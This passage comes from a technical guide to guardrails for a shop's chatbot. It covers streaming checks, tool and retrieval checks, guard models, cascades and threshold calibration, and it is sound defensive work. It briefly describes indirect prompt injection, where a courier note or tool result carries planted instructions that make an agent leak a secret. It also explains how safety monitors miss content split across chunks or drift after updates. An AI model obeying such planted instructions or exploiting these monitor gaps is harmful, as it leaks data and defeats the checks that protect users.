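| Show text as it arrives and check every 100 tokens | No added wait | 110 tokens |
| Show everything and check afterwards | No added wait | 300 tokens |

The 110 tokens come from a simple formula:

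unchecked text = tokens between checks + writing speed × time per check

Here the total is 100 + 50 × 0.2 = 110 tokens. The model writes the last ten while the check is running, and all of them reach the screen. The total is roughly 80 words, enough for a short set of instructions.

Checking the whole reply gives the check the most context, but the customer waits six seconds before seeing any text. Checking in chunks cuts the wait to 2.2 seconds. The application can then display each approved chunk at 50 tokens a second. The next chunk is ready just as the previous one finishes displaying, so the text streams without pauses after the initial wait.

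When a reply is checked in chunks, a harmful passage can be split across two of them, with each half looking harmless. NVIDIA's guardrail library therefore includes the last 50 tokens of one chunk in the next check by default, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. With the shop's chunks, the second check would read tokens 51 to 200. This helps when a sentence is cut in half, but not when harm builds up over a long reply. Checking the whole reply so far each time would catch more of that harm, but the guard would read 600 tokens in total (100, then 200, then 300) instead of 300.

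*SentGuard* (2026) proposes splitting the reply at the ends of sentences instead, and showing only sentences that have passed the check. It argues that checking every token leads to unstable verdicts and false alarms, because fragments carry too little meaning. With sentences of 20 tokens, the shop's customer would see the first words after 0.6 seconds, but each reply would need 15 checks.

By default, NVIDIA's library shows each chunk before checking it. As NVIDIA describes the process, the library waits for the chunk to fill up whether it shows the text before or after the check. Showing it first would therefore cut the wait for the shop's customer only from 2.2 seconds to 2.0, and the customer could see 100 unchecked tokens. The time saved isn't worth that risk, and the developer can have each chunk checked first by setting `stream_first` to false. Amazon's Bedrock holds text back by default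 until the check finishes, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

In LiteLLM, a custom guard in the `post_call` mode checks a streamed reply only after delivery, so it can log a harmful reply but can't block it. Some built-in guards in the same mode hold the reply back. A developer who replaces one of these with a custom guard could therefore lose the ability to block streamed replies, even if the mode stays the same.

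Pattern rules need much less delay than guard models. LiteLLM lets a guard withhold the last few characters of the stream so that the first part of a match isn't sent before the rest arrives. A 16-digit card number with spaces is 19 characters long, so a rule for card numbers has to withhold only about 19 characters.

If a check blocks a reply halfway through, the application has already sent a success code and perhaps some of the text. NVIDIA's library ends the stream with an error object. The chat window has to recognise this object, remove the partial reply and show the shop's refusal. The application should also delete the blocked text from the conversation history, or it will send it back to the model with the customer's next message.

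### Retrieved documents and tool calls

A simple wrapper checks only the customer's message and the final reply, but a chatbot with tools handles other texts in between. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the application may add a help page to the prompt. The model then writes a tool call with the order number, and the shop's system returns a record that includes a note from the courier. Any text from outside the shop could contain instructions meant for the model, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Datadog demonstrates a case in which such instructions make an agent leak a secret through a tool it is allowed to use. A check on the customer's message alone would miss this attack because the instructions are in a different text.

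Each kind of text needs its check at a different moment:

- a retrieved document, before the application adds it to the prompt
- a tool's arguments, after the model writes the call and before the tool runs
- a tool's result, before the model reads it
- a tool's description, when the application loads the list of tools, if another company supplies it

To save time on every request, the shop can check its help pages when it adds them to the search index and again when the policy changes. It can't do this with tool results, which are new each time.

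A gateway may not check every part of a request. By default, a request guard in the gateway agentgateway reads only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and ordinary messages. According to agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, only two types of guard can also read tool calls, and the developer has to turn that on.

LiteLLM can check the arguments, results and descriptions of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. If a tool's description fails the check, LiteLLM hides the tool and refuses calls to it. But LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* notes that guards chosen for a request do not apply to the tool calls it triggers, so the developer has to turn them on globally. When a guard blocks one of these calls, LiteLLM by default passes the block to the model as the tool's result and returns a success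 code for the request, so the block won't show up in a log that counts only error codes.

Amazon has taken a similar approach. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an API that lets a developer choose different checks for each step of an agent's work. The API returns severity and confidence scores, and the developer decides how to act on them. The shop could use it to check a courier's note for planted instructions and a tool's arguments for personal data.

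### One record for every verdict

The shop can switch between hosted and local checks easily only if both return verdicts in the same form. A record with six fields is enough. Here it is for two checks that block a violent message and one that fails:

| Field | Hosted check | Local guard model | Failed hosted check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Block | Block | Empty |
| Category | Violence | Violence | Empty |
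| Score | 0.91 | Empty | Empty |
| Source | Hosted endpoint and model version | Llama Guard 3, 1B | Hosted endpoint |
| Policy version | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Reason for failure | Empty | Empty | Timeout |

If a check fails to return a decision, the decision field in the log stays empty, even if the application then lets the text through. Otherwise the log would show an "allow" that no check returned. The logged source and policy version help explain a sudden rise in blocks, which could come from a new policy or from a provider replacing the model behind its endpoint.

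Mozilla.ai's open-source library any-guardrail wraps many guards so that they all return the same type of result. Its documentation page *Types* lists the result's fields, including `valid` (true or false), `score`, `categories`, and a usage record with the model's name and the time taken. The result has no named field for the policy version or the reason for a failure, though the general field `extra` could hold both. Since `valid` has only two values, the developer needs to decide how to represent "unsure".

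The score can also be missing. Inan and colleagues' guard model, Llama Guard, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and a list of category codes, and any-guardrail leaves the score empty for this model. Code that reads an empty score as zero would treat content as harmless even when Llama Guard flags it.

LiteLLM's version works over a network, so the guard can run anywhere and in any programming language. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* specifies that the gateway sends the texts, any images and tool calls, and a label that distinguishes requests from responses. The guard returns `BLOCKED`, `NONE` (no change) or `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` (the guard changed the text), with a reason if it blocks. The developer can swap a hosted guard for a local one by changing an address. But the result has no fields for a score or category, so the shop has to apply the threshold and log the scores in the guard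 itself.

Whichever interface the shop uses, its code should reject any answer that does not fit the record. In Pydantic's library for building agents, for example, a guard should return true to allow a text and false to block it. If the guard returns the word "unsafe" instead, Python counts it as true, as it does any non-empty text, and the library lets the checked text through with only a warning to the developer. Pydantic plans to make this an error.

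### A latency budget for the shop

Pal and colleagues set Uber's time limit for guard calls by asking how much of the application's total response time a guard could use before people noticed. They decided that nine out of ten calls should take under 100 milliseconds. The guard met this target at 57 to 61 milliseconds, excluding network time.

The shop can add up its own delays in the same way. This budget assumes that the model takes 600 milliseconds to start writing and that the shop checks every 100 tokens before showing them:

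| Step | Input check before the model call | Input check beside the model call |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and card-number rule | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Hosted input check | 200 ms | No added wait |
| Model starts writing | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Model writes the first 100 tokens | 2,000 ms | 2,000 ms |
| Hosted output check | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| First words appear | 3,005 ms | 2,805 ms |

Running the input check at the same time as the model call saves only 200 milliseconds, or about 7%, while halving the chunks to 50 tokens saves a second. The shop should therefore shorten the chunks first. It may well keep the input check before the model call, where it can stop a harmful message from reaching the provider.

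If the shop adds a second input check, perhaps for medical questions, it can run both at once and wait only as long as the slower one takes. Slow responses become more common, though. If each check is independently slow 10% of the time, at least one will be slow 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²).

Shorter chunks also mean more work for the local guard during an outage. With 100-token chunks, each request needs one input check and three output checks, or 4.6 checks a second on average. With 50-token chunks, each request needs seven checks in total, or 8.1 a second. At the speed Lu measured, the shop's server can handle just under eight a second. Unless the guard reads short chunks much faster, the shop will need to go back to longer ones in fallback mode.

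## Choosing checks that run locally

The kind of check determines how many texts the shop's own server can handle. A pattern rule takes less than a millisecond, a small guard model takes tens of milliseconds on a GPU, and a model that reasons about a written policy can take seconds. Faster checks also need less hardware and have fewer parts that can break, so it makes sense to start with them and add a slower one only for content they miss.

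### Rules and patterns

A rule looks for a fixed string or a pattern, such as 16 digits with optional spaces between them. Traefik's *Building multi vendor AI safety pipelines* describes pattern rules that run inside the company's gateway in under a millisecond, with no GPU and no network call. A rule always gives the same result for the same text, so it is easy to test. Rules can also block replies that contain details of the company's own systems, such as internal network addresses.

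Traefik reasonably argues that using a model to detect card numbers would add cost and delay without improving detection. However, a pattern match alone can flag a 16-digit parcel number as a card number. The last digit of a card number is a check digit calculated from the others, so a rule that verifies it will discard about nine in ten 16-digit numbers that are not card numbers.

Rules don't work when the harm depends on meaning. "Do you sell ibuprofen?" and "How much ibuprofen can I take?" both match a word list that includes "ibuprofen", but only the second is a request for medical advice. A longer list catches more harmful messages but also annoys more customers who just want to buy something.

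Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) shows how to write and test checks in a notebook on one machine, without a language model, GPU or cloud account. It uses NVIDIA's guardrail library, in which a check can be any function that returns yes or no for a text, so the shop can keep its rules and guard models in the same framework.

### Encoder classifiers

An encoder classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can learn to tell the two ibuprofen questions apart. LeanGuard, which Na released in June 2026, is an encoder with 395 million parameters. It produces its verdicts in a single pass:

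1. A tokenizer splits the customer's message, and the model's reply if there is one, into tokens and gives each token a number.
2. The encoder processes all the tokens together, so the words on both sides of "ibuprofen" affect how it represents that word.
3. The encoder condenses the whole text into one list of numbers, h.
4. Three small output heads each multiply h by their own table of weights, W. One head scores whether the request is harmful, another whether the reply refuses or complies, and the last whether the reply is harmful.
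5. For each head, the answer with the higher score becomes the verdict.

In symbols, the verdict of head k is argmax(Wₖh). Na trained the encoder and all three heads together on 127,465 public examples.

The refusal head lets the shop count refusals without a list of typical refusal phrases. LeanGuard has no head for the category of harm, so that field in the shop's record would stay empty. Na runs LeanGuard on at most 512 tokens. That is enough for one of the shop's 300-token replies and the customer's message, but longer documents need splitting.

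Many recent guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. To find out whether the reasoning helps, Na trained the same base model twice on the same data and changed only whether it had to reason first. These are the average F1 scores:

| Base model | Parameters | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 0.22 billion | 72.97 | 80.02 |
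| ModernBERT (LeanGuard) | 0.395 billion | not applicable | 82.90 |

For Llama, the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Reasoning hurt T5 a lot, but Na gives that result less weight because errors can build up as T5 generates text. LeanGuard's lead over the other two could come from its newer training rather than from being an encoder, so the clean comparison is within the Llama row.

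A guard's reasoning probably comes too late to affect its verdict. Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each text and took the majority verdict, which differed from the original verdict on only 5% of texts. The guard's internal confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

The reasoning guard also did badly when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 10.1% of harmful texts, compared with LeanGuard's 44.8%. For the shop, that would mean catching 101 harmful requests a day instead of 448. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they barely distinguish doubtful texts from clear ones.

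Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation that a reasoning guard needs. The estimate counts every token of reasoning as a fresh pass over the whole text, but ordinary serving software keeps earlier results in memory, so the real saving in computation is probably much smaller. The saving in time is still large because a model has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

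Na also warns that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. Most of their questions resemble "is this message a threat?", which a guard can answer in a single pass. Reasoning might well help with a rule that has several steps, such as "offer a refund only if the parcel arrived damaged and the customer reported it within 14 days". The guards trained to reason in the experiment were also all small, with up to 3 billion parameters.

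Two other results are somewhat encouraging for a shop that wants to train an encoder on its own conversations. The encoder still scored 81.43 with a quarter of the training examples, about 32,000. It scored 80.56 after Na flipped 30% of the training labels at random. Real labelling mistakes are rarely random, though. If the shop's staff all misread the same slang as a threat, the encoder will learn the same mistake.

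### Small generative guards

A generative guard uses a chatbot's kind of model to produce a verdict. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, released in September 2026, has 0.6 billion parameters and writes a single token. Its template puts a fixed safety policy in front of the conversation. The model then scores every token that could come next, and the guard compares the scores of just two of them, s for "safe" and u for "unsafe":

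p(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eˢ + eᵘ)

If the result is above 0.5, the verdict is unsafe.

A developer shouldn't expect a prompt alone to turn a small chat model into a guard. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared its trained guard with Qwen3-0.6B, the general-purpose model it was built from, prompted to act as a guard. On an English test set, the prompted model missed 87% of harmful requests, while the trained guard missed 21%. The prompts also differed, so training may not account for the whole gap.

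Oblakov and colleagues compared their guard with 34 others on 19 groups of tests. It came third overall, and its median latency of 14.3 milliseconds was the lowest among the 15 guards they compared in detail. The table shows eight of those, with F1 scores multiplied by 100. Aegis 2.0 is a set of English prompts and replies, and ToxicChat contains messages that people sent to a public chatbot.

| Guard | Parameters | Median latency | Aegis 2.0 prompts | Aegis 2.0 replies | ToxicChat |
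|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 14.3 ms | 82 | 80 | 51 |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | 3 billion | 14.7 ms | 85 | 81 | 61 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 billion | 16.9 ms | 86 | 77 | 53 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 20.5 ms | 73 | 61 | 18 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 37.2 ms | 85 | 82 | 55 |
| SingGuard | 2 billion | 53.4 ms | 84 | 82 | 54 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8 billion | 71.8 ms | 85 | 78 | 55 |
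| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 152.7 ms | 86 | 84 | 58 |

For a shop with English-speaking customers, Shieldstral is probably a better choice than HiveTraceGuard-Pro because it did better on all three English tests at almost the same speed. HiveTraceGuard-Pro works best in Russian, and it missed 58% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat. Qwen3Guard-Gen with 8 billion parameters, the slowest model in the table, took ten times as long as Shieldstral. It scored one point higher than Shieldstral on prompts and three points higher on replies, but three points lower on ToxicChat.

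HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks third partly because of the choice of tests. Its developers wrote three of the 19 test groups and used them while building the guard. Without those three, it falls to fifth. At least 27% of the Russian test for attempts to override an application's instructions also overlaps with the training data, so the guard's 99.9% recall there is weak evidence that it would catch new attempts.

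The speeds depend heavily on the server. The same HiveTraceGuard-Pro model took 32.75 milliseconds under a different configuration, more than twice as long. Oblakov and colleagues sent one request at a time, so the figures don't show how the guards behave when many customers write at once.

The evidence for using HiveTraceGuard-Pro as an output check is weaker still. The tests presented each reply to the guard as if a user had written it, which is not how an application would normally use the guard. On a small set of Russian role-play conversations that the developers had held back until the end, the guard wrongly flagged 40 of 71 safe replies. A shop's rate could be very different, so it should measure that rate before letting the guard block anything.

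### Models that read a written policy

Almost all of these guards apply a definition of harm learned in training. To add medical advice to that definition, the shop has to collect examples and retrain the guard. The others take a written policy as input with each text, so the shop only has to edit the policy.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy and the text, reasons in writing, and then returns a label. OpenAI released it in October 2025 in two versions, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Developers can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort.

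Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes a complete policy for this model. It defines its terms, lists what counts as a violation, gives example messages with the right answers, and fixes the format of the output. It also distinguishes a request for harmful help from a mention of the same subject in news, fiction or education. A policy on medical advice for the shop could follow the same plan:

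- Definition: medical advice means telling someone what to take or do about a symptom or an illness.
- Violation: "How much ibuprofen can I take for a headache?"
- Allowed: "Do you sell ibuprofen?" and "My thermometer arrived broken."
- Output: one word, either "violation" or "allowed".

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The 20-billion-parameter safeguard model got 43.6% of texts right, compared with 32.1% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. Checking one policy at a time is easier but requires a separate call for each policy.

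On ToxicChat, the smaller safeguard model scored 79.9, and none of the 15 guards that Oblakov and colleagues compared in detail scored above 61. OpenAI wrote a policy for that test, while most of the other guards used their own definitions of harm and were scored against labels based on someone else's. The gap therefore reflects the value of a fitting policy at least as much as the quality of the model. The 120-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower on ToxicChat, at 79.3, and only 2.7 points higher on the test with several policies, so few teams will have a reason to run it.

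OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model takes too much time and computation to check everything on a large platform. The model's written reasoning can also contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the developer's policy. It may help a developer debug the policy, but it shouldn't go to a customer as the official reason for a block.

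Shieldstral takes a median of 14.7 milliseconds to score text and images against a policy written in ordinary language, so applying a written policy doesn't have to take seconds of reasoning. But its scores in the table come from general safety tests, so they don't measure how well it would apply the shop's rule on medical advice.

Decision models, which appeared in autumn 2026, are another option. A decision model takes a question and a fixed set of answers from the developer and returns a label or a probability without writing text. The first, TypeSafe's Jev, is available only as a hosted service. According to Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026), Cloudflare and Perplexity have released similar models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, so a shop can run those itself.

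In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) tested six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent, looking for mistakes such as failed bookings. Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter model could reach 80% precision and 80% recall at a suitable threshold, but the smaller of Cloudflare's two models could not. Finding threats is a different task from finding failed bookings, so the shop would have to repeat the test on its own messages.

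### Cascades

OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its own safety reasoning model should check. In some cases the reasoning model runs in the background so the user doesn't wait, and OpenAI steps in afterwards if the model finds something unsafe. Anthropic's filter for weapons questions uses a similar arrangement, and a shop can build one from a small guard model and gpt-oss-safeguard.

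The average cost of checking a text in such a cascade is

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the small guard, c₂ is the cost of the reasoning model, and p is the share of texts that the small guard passes on. Suppose that the small guard takes 15 milliseconds and the reasoning model takes 2 seconds. The shop sets the small guard's threshold low, so that it flags 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. The reasoning model then blocks 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 5% of the harmless ones:

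| | Requests per day | Small guard passes on | Reasoning model blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 855 |
| Harmless | 99,000 | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,850 | 1,350 |

The small guard uses 1,500 seconds of GPU time a day and the reasoning model uses 21,700, for a total of 6.4 hours. Running the reasoning model on every request would take 55.6 hours a day, which would require three GPUs if each handles one text at a time. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per GPU, three GPUs cost $144 a day and one costs $48.

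Most customers wait 15 milliseconds for the input check, but about one in nine waits two seconds longer, and nearly all of those customers have done nothing wrong. At four times the average traffic, the reasoning model would receive a request every two seconds, which is exactly as fast as it can finish them one at a time. It would need to process several at once to keep a queue from growing.

The cascade's recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. It cannot exceed the small guard's recall, because the 50 harmful requests that the small guard clears never reach the reasoning model. The small guard's threshold therefore has to be low. The low threshold also makes the small guard unreliable for making final decisions when the reasoning model is down, since more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

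DoorDash, a US food-delivery company, uses a cascade to screen chat messages between customers and couriers. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes the original three layers. A free hosted moderation API with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model checked the rest, and a slower, more precise one judged the few that still looked suspicious. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million examples and trained its own small model to replace the first two layers.

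The remaining language model scores each suspicious message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. Pereira recommends asking for scores because they allow different responses. With scores instead of a single "unsafe" label, DoorDash can choose to censor a swear word, block an insult, and let a courier cancel the order after a threat.

Pereira's two accounts differ on how much traffic reaches the language model. The article says that the small model handles 99.8% of messages alone. In a later talk, also called *SafeChat*, Pereira said that fewer than 10% reach the language model. QCon AI's *After It Works* gives a similar figure for the platform that DoorDash built afterwards. At 4 million messages a day, the first account implies 8,000 calls to the language model and the second up to 400,000. A developer planning a cascade should measure the share of real traffic that reaches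 the language model before buying hardware, and allow for 10% until then.

Low- and medium-severity safety incidents fell by half after DoorDash introduced the system, though other changes at the company may have contributed. Chat between two people differs from chat with a model, but the saving comes from most messages being harmless, which is also true at the shop.

### Local guards that need a hosted service

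LionGuard 2, a classifier for the languages of Singapore, looks well suited to being a local check. Its 0.85 million parameters take up 3.2 megabytes on disk. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *LIONGUARD 2* that it runs on a CPU and that a developer can retrain it in under two minutes. It scored 88.1 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, although some of the same people built that test.

But the classifier takes an embedding as input instead of text. This embedding is a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and OpenAI's API computes it. When the API is down, LionGuard 2 can't classify anything, even though its own file is on the shop's server. It would be an especially poor fallback for OpenAI's moderation endpoint, because one outage could stop both.

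The embedding API call takes up about 98% of the processing time. It handles around 250 tokens a second, while the classifier handles 15,000, so a 100-token message takes about 0.4 seconds.

A developer can avoid the API by training the same small classifier on embeddings from a model that runs locally. Tan and colleagues tried three such models, and the best scored 61.4 on Singlish, far below 88.1. That model's scores for Chinese, Malay and Tamil are identical to those of another company's model in the same table, which suggests a copying error. The shop should run its own comparison before ruling out local embeddings, particularly if its customers write in standard English.

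Some ready-made checks in NVIDIA's library also rely on the application's main language model for a verdict, so they stop working when the provider does. Other guards may download their model from a public website each time they start, so they can run for months without trouble and then fail when someone restarts the server during a network outage.

The shop can find these dependencies on a test machine by blocking all outgoing traffic, restarting the guard, and sending it new messages. The restart is needed because a running guard already has its model in memory. The messages should be new because a guard that stores embeddings could still check texts it has seen before.

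To pass this test, the guard needs these files on the shop's own machines:

- The model's weights, in a fixed version. If the developer of the model publishes an update, the shop can test it before switching.
- The tokenizer and the chat template. A mismatched tokenizer gives the model the wrong numbers, and the guard may return confident nonsense without raising an error.
- The policy text, with its version number. HiveTraceGuard-Pro keeps its policy inside the template and silently drops any system message that the application supplies, so a developer who writes a policy there will see no effect.
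- The software that runs the model, including any libraries it normally downloads.
- The licence. HiveTraceGuard-Pro and gpt-oss-safeguard use Apache 2.0, while Meta's Llama Guard models come with Meta's own conditions. Oblakov and colleagues have not finished checking the licences of all their training data, which a cautious legal department may want to know.

A few dozen test messages with their expected verdicts should be stored alongside these files. Running them after every restart takes seconds and will reveal a wrong tokenizer.

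### Choosing for three budgets

If the shop has only a CPU, it should combine its rules with an encoder such as LeanGuard. Na provides it in ONNX, a file format that many programs can run without a GPU. The small generative guard that Lu tested also runs on a CPU, but it is too slow for a busy evening. The shop should time LeanGuard on its own processor before assuming it will be faster. To catch medical questions and other topics that are inappropriate only for a shop, it will have to label some of its own conversations and train an encoder on them.

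With one small GPU, the shop can run Shieldstral, which can apply the shop's own policy and did well in English. Its weights need about 6 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter. If Russian-speaking customers matter more, the shop can use HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which needs about 2 gigabytes for texts of up to 2,048 tokens. With 50-token chunks and four times the average traffic, the shop has to run about 32 checks a second. A guard that takes 15 milliseconds per check can handle 66 a second, but one that takes 33 milliseconds can handle only 30, so a poorly configured server could fall behind.

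If several applications share a GPU server, it may be worth running a cascade on it, with a small guard first and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard second. Each application can send its own policy to gpt-oss-safeguard. The server should have at least 16 gigabytes of GPU memory for that model alone. Since the chatbot reaches this server over a network and competes with other applications for it, the shop should keep its rules and a small encoder on the chatbot's own machine.

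## Setting thresholds

The same threshold can produce very different numbers of false alarms on different texts. Oblakov and colleagues measured the errors of HiveTraceGuard-Pro with its threshold fixed at 0.5. Across all their tests, it caught 84.4% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless ones. On plainly written Russian requests, it caught about 95% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. If 1% of the shop's 100,000 daily requests are harmful, those rates would give these results:

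| | Rates from all tests | Rates from plain Russian requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 844 | 950 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 26,532 | 1,584 |
| Share of flags that are right | 3% | 37% |

Both columns use benchmark rates to illustrate the arithmetic, so the shop still has to measure its own traffic. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = h × r / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

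where h is the harmful share of traffic, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. When h is 1%, even a guard that catches everything needs a false-positive rate of about 1% before half its flags are right. If only 0.2% of requests are harmful, which is closer to what Chu and colleagues found among prompts to a Taiwanese assistant, the 37% in the table drops to 11%.

### Reading the threshold off real traffic

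Since false alarms depend so heavily on the traffic, the shop should start from its own messages:

1. Take a random sample and have staff label each message as harmful or harmless under the shop's policy.
2. Decide what false-positive rate is tolerable. At 1%, the guard would wrongly flag 990 requests a day.
3. Score the harmless messages and find the threshold that gives this rate.
4. Measure recall at that threshold on the harmful messages, and report it with an interval.
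5. Repeat this for each important category and language, and separately for messages and replies.

For the third step, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, give an exact rule, which they tested on email filters. They compare each new text x with n harmless examples:

p(x) = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

The filter flags x if p(x) is no higher than the target rate. With 1,000 harmless examples and a 1% target, at most nine examples can score as high as a flagged text, so the threshold is the tenth-highest harmless score. With fewer than 99 examples, the filter can't flag anything at a 1% target, because p(x) never gets that low.

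If new harmless traffic resembles the sample, this rule keeps the false-positive rate at or below the target on average, but a threshold set from a single sample can still exceed it. In Bista and colleagues' tests, the rate averaged 0.6% with either 100 or 1,000 examples, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 to 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 examples.

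Labelling matters because a random sample of 1,000 messages will contain about ten harmful ones. If those stay in the harmless set, they may get the ten highest scores and push the threshold so high that the guard catches almost no harmful messages. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, deliberately produced this failure with probes inside language models. When high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of a 1,000-prompt reference set, the probes flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

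Staff can save time by sorting the sample by score and reading from the top until they find ten harmless messages. This is enough to set the threshold but not to measure recall, because the harmful messages the guard misses are further down the list.

Recall is much more expensive to measure. For a recall of r on n harmful texts, the Wilson interval, which Oblakov and colleagues use for their smallest test set, is

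(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here is what it gives for a recall of 80%:

| Harmful messages caught | 95% interval for recall | Random messages to label if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 1,000 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 10,000 |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% | 40,000 |

Few shops will label 40,000 messages. Synthetic harmful examples take less work, but they can be too easy to catch. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that one defence caught 86.2% of original malicious texts and 99.9% of synthetic ones. If the shop adds synthetic examples, it should report recall on them separately.

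### Categories and languages

OpenAI suggests starting with its endpoint's overall flag and using the categories and their scores for tasks such as logging and choosing messages for human review. Separate thresholds let the shop be strict about threats and relaxed about swearing, but the false alarms add up. If each of the 13 categories wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the guard could wrongly flag up to 13% of them.

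Keeping the total false-positive rate at 1% would limit each category to about 0.08%. At that level, Bista and colleagues' rule would need about 1,300 harmless examples before it could flag anything. It is more practical to set separate thresholds for the three or four categories that matter most to the shop, and one shared threshold for the highest score among the others.

Changing the threshold can't fix a guard that ranks texts badly. Oblakov and colleagues report an AUROC (the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one) of 0.985 on a Russian test set and 0.888 on an English one. Choosing the best threshold for the English set barely improved the results, so a shop with mostly English-speaking customers needs a different guard. A different threshold noticeably improved the results for Russian replies, which is a good reason to tune the thresholds for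 messages and replies separately.

### When a threshold stops working

A threshold can fail when customers start writing about something new. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a test of a guard that compares texts by similarity. The guard's threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. After the tasks and the format of the source material changed, the guard wrongly flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. Zero alarms in 192 replies would be very unlikely if the true rate were above about 1.6%, so bad luck in the calibration sample can't explain the increase.

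Smaller changes in traffic can also raise the share of harmless prompts that a guard flags. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven guards and probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts from one public collection of chatbot conversations. With the same thresholds, they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from a second collection. The shop should therefore label a fresh sample after it launches a new product line or opens in another country.

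The guard model can also change while the traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim kept probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the language models the probes ran on. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC barely changed because the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but many harmless scores were now above the old threshold. In the nine comparisons from the study's first phase, resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target.

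A hosted check's scores can shift in the same way when OpenAI replaces the model behind its endpoint. The shop can catch this by storing its labelled sample and rescoring it every night. Because the messages never change, any real jump in the number of flags must come from the guard.

The "unsure" verdict needs two thresholds, one for blocking and a lower one for sending a text to a person or a slower model. These can also work less well on new kinds of text. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard whose confidence threshold let it decide at least 80% of development cases by itself. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, it decided only 34% to 42%, although extra training to calibrate its confidence scores made the threshold carry over better. A team that had hired reviewers for a fifth of its traffic would have to review about three-fifths on such texts.

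### Scores that are hard to tune

Some models give too few distinct scores for a threshold to be adjusted finely. Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing, and it gave only ten distinct values. One threshold caught 56.4% of unwanted emails at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the next caught 88.7% at 1.5%. A developer who needed to keep false positives below 1% would have to use the first threshold. Averaging three runs with some randomness gave 105 distinct values and caught 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but it tripled the number of model calls. A fine-tuned encoder gave 1,176 distinct values and caught 99.5% at 0.6%.

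Tied scores can also cause false alarms. For Claude Sonnet 4, Bista and colleagues used ordinary validation data to choose a threshold with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, but it flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails in the test. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The code may have flagged every email that scored exactly at the threshold. Developers using coarse scores should check whether the guard flags texts at the threshold or only above it.

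Reasoning guards like the one Na tested are even harder to tune. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. Karne found that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard needed a threshold within a hundred-millionth of 1 to reach a 1% false-positive rate, and that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs. With a model like this, editing the written policy will probably help the shop more than adjusting the threshold.

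### Which error matters more

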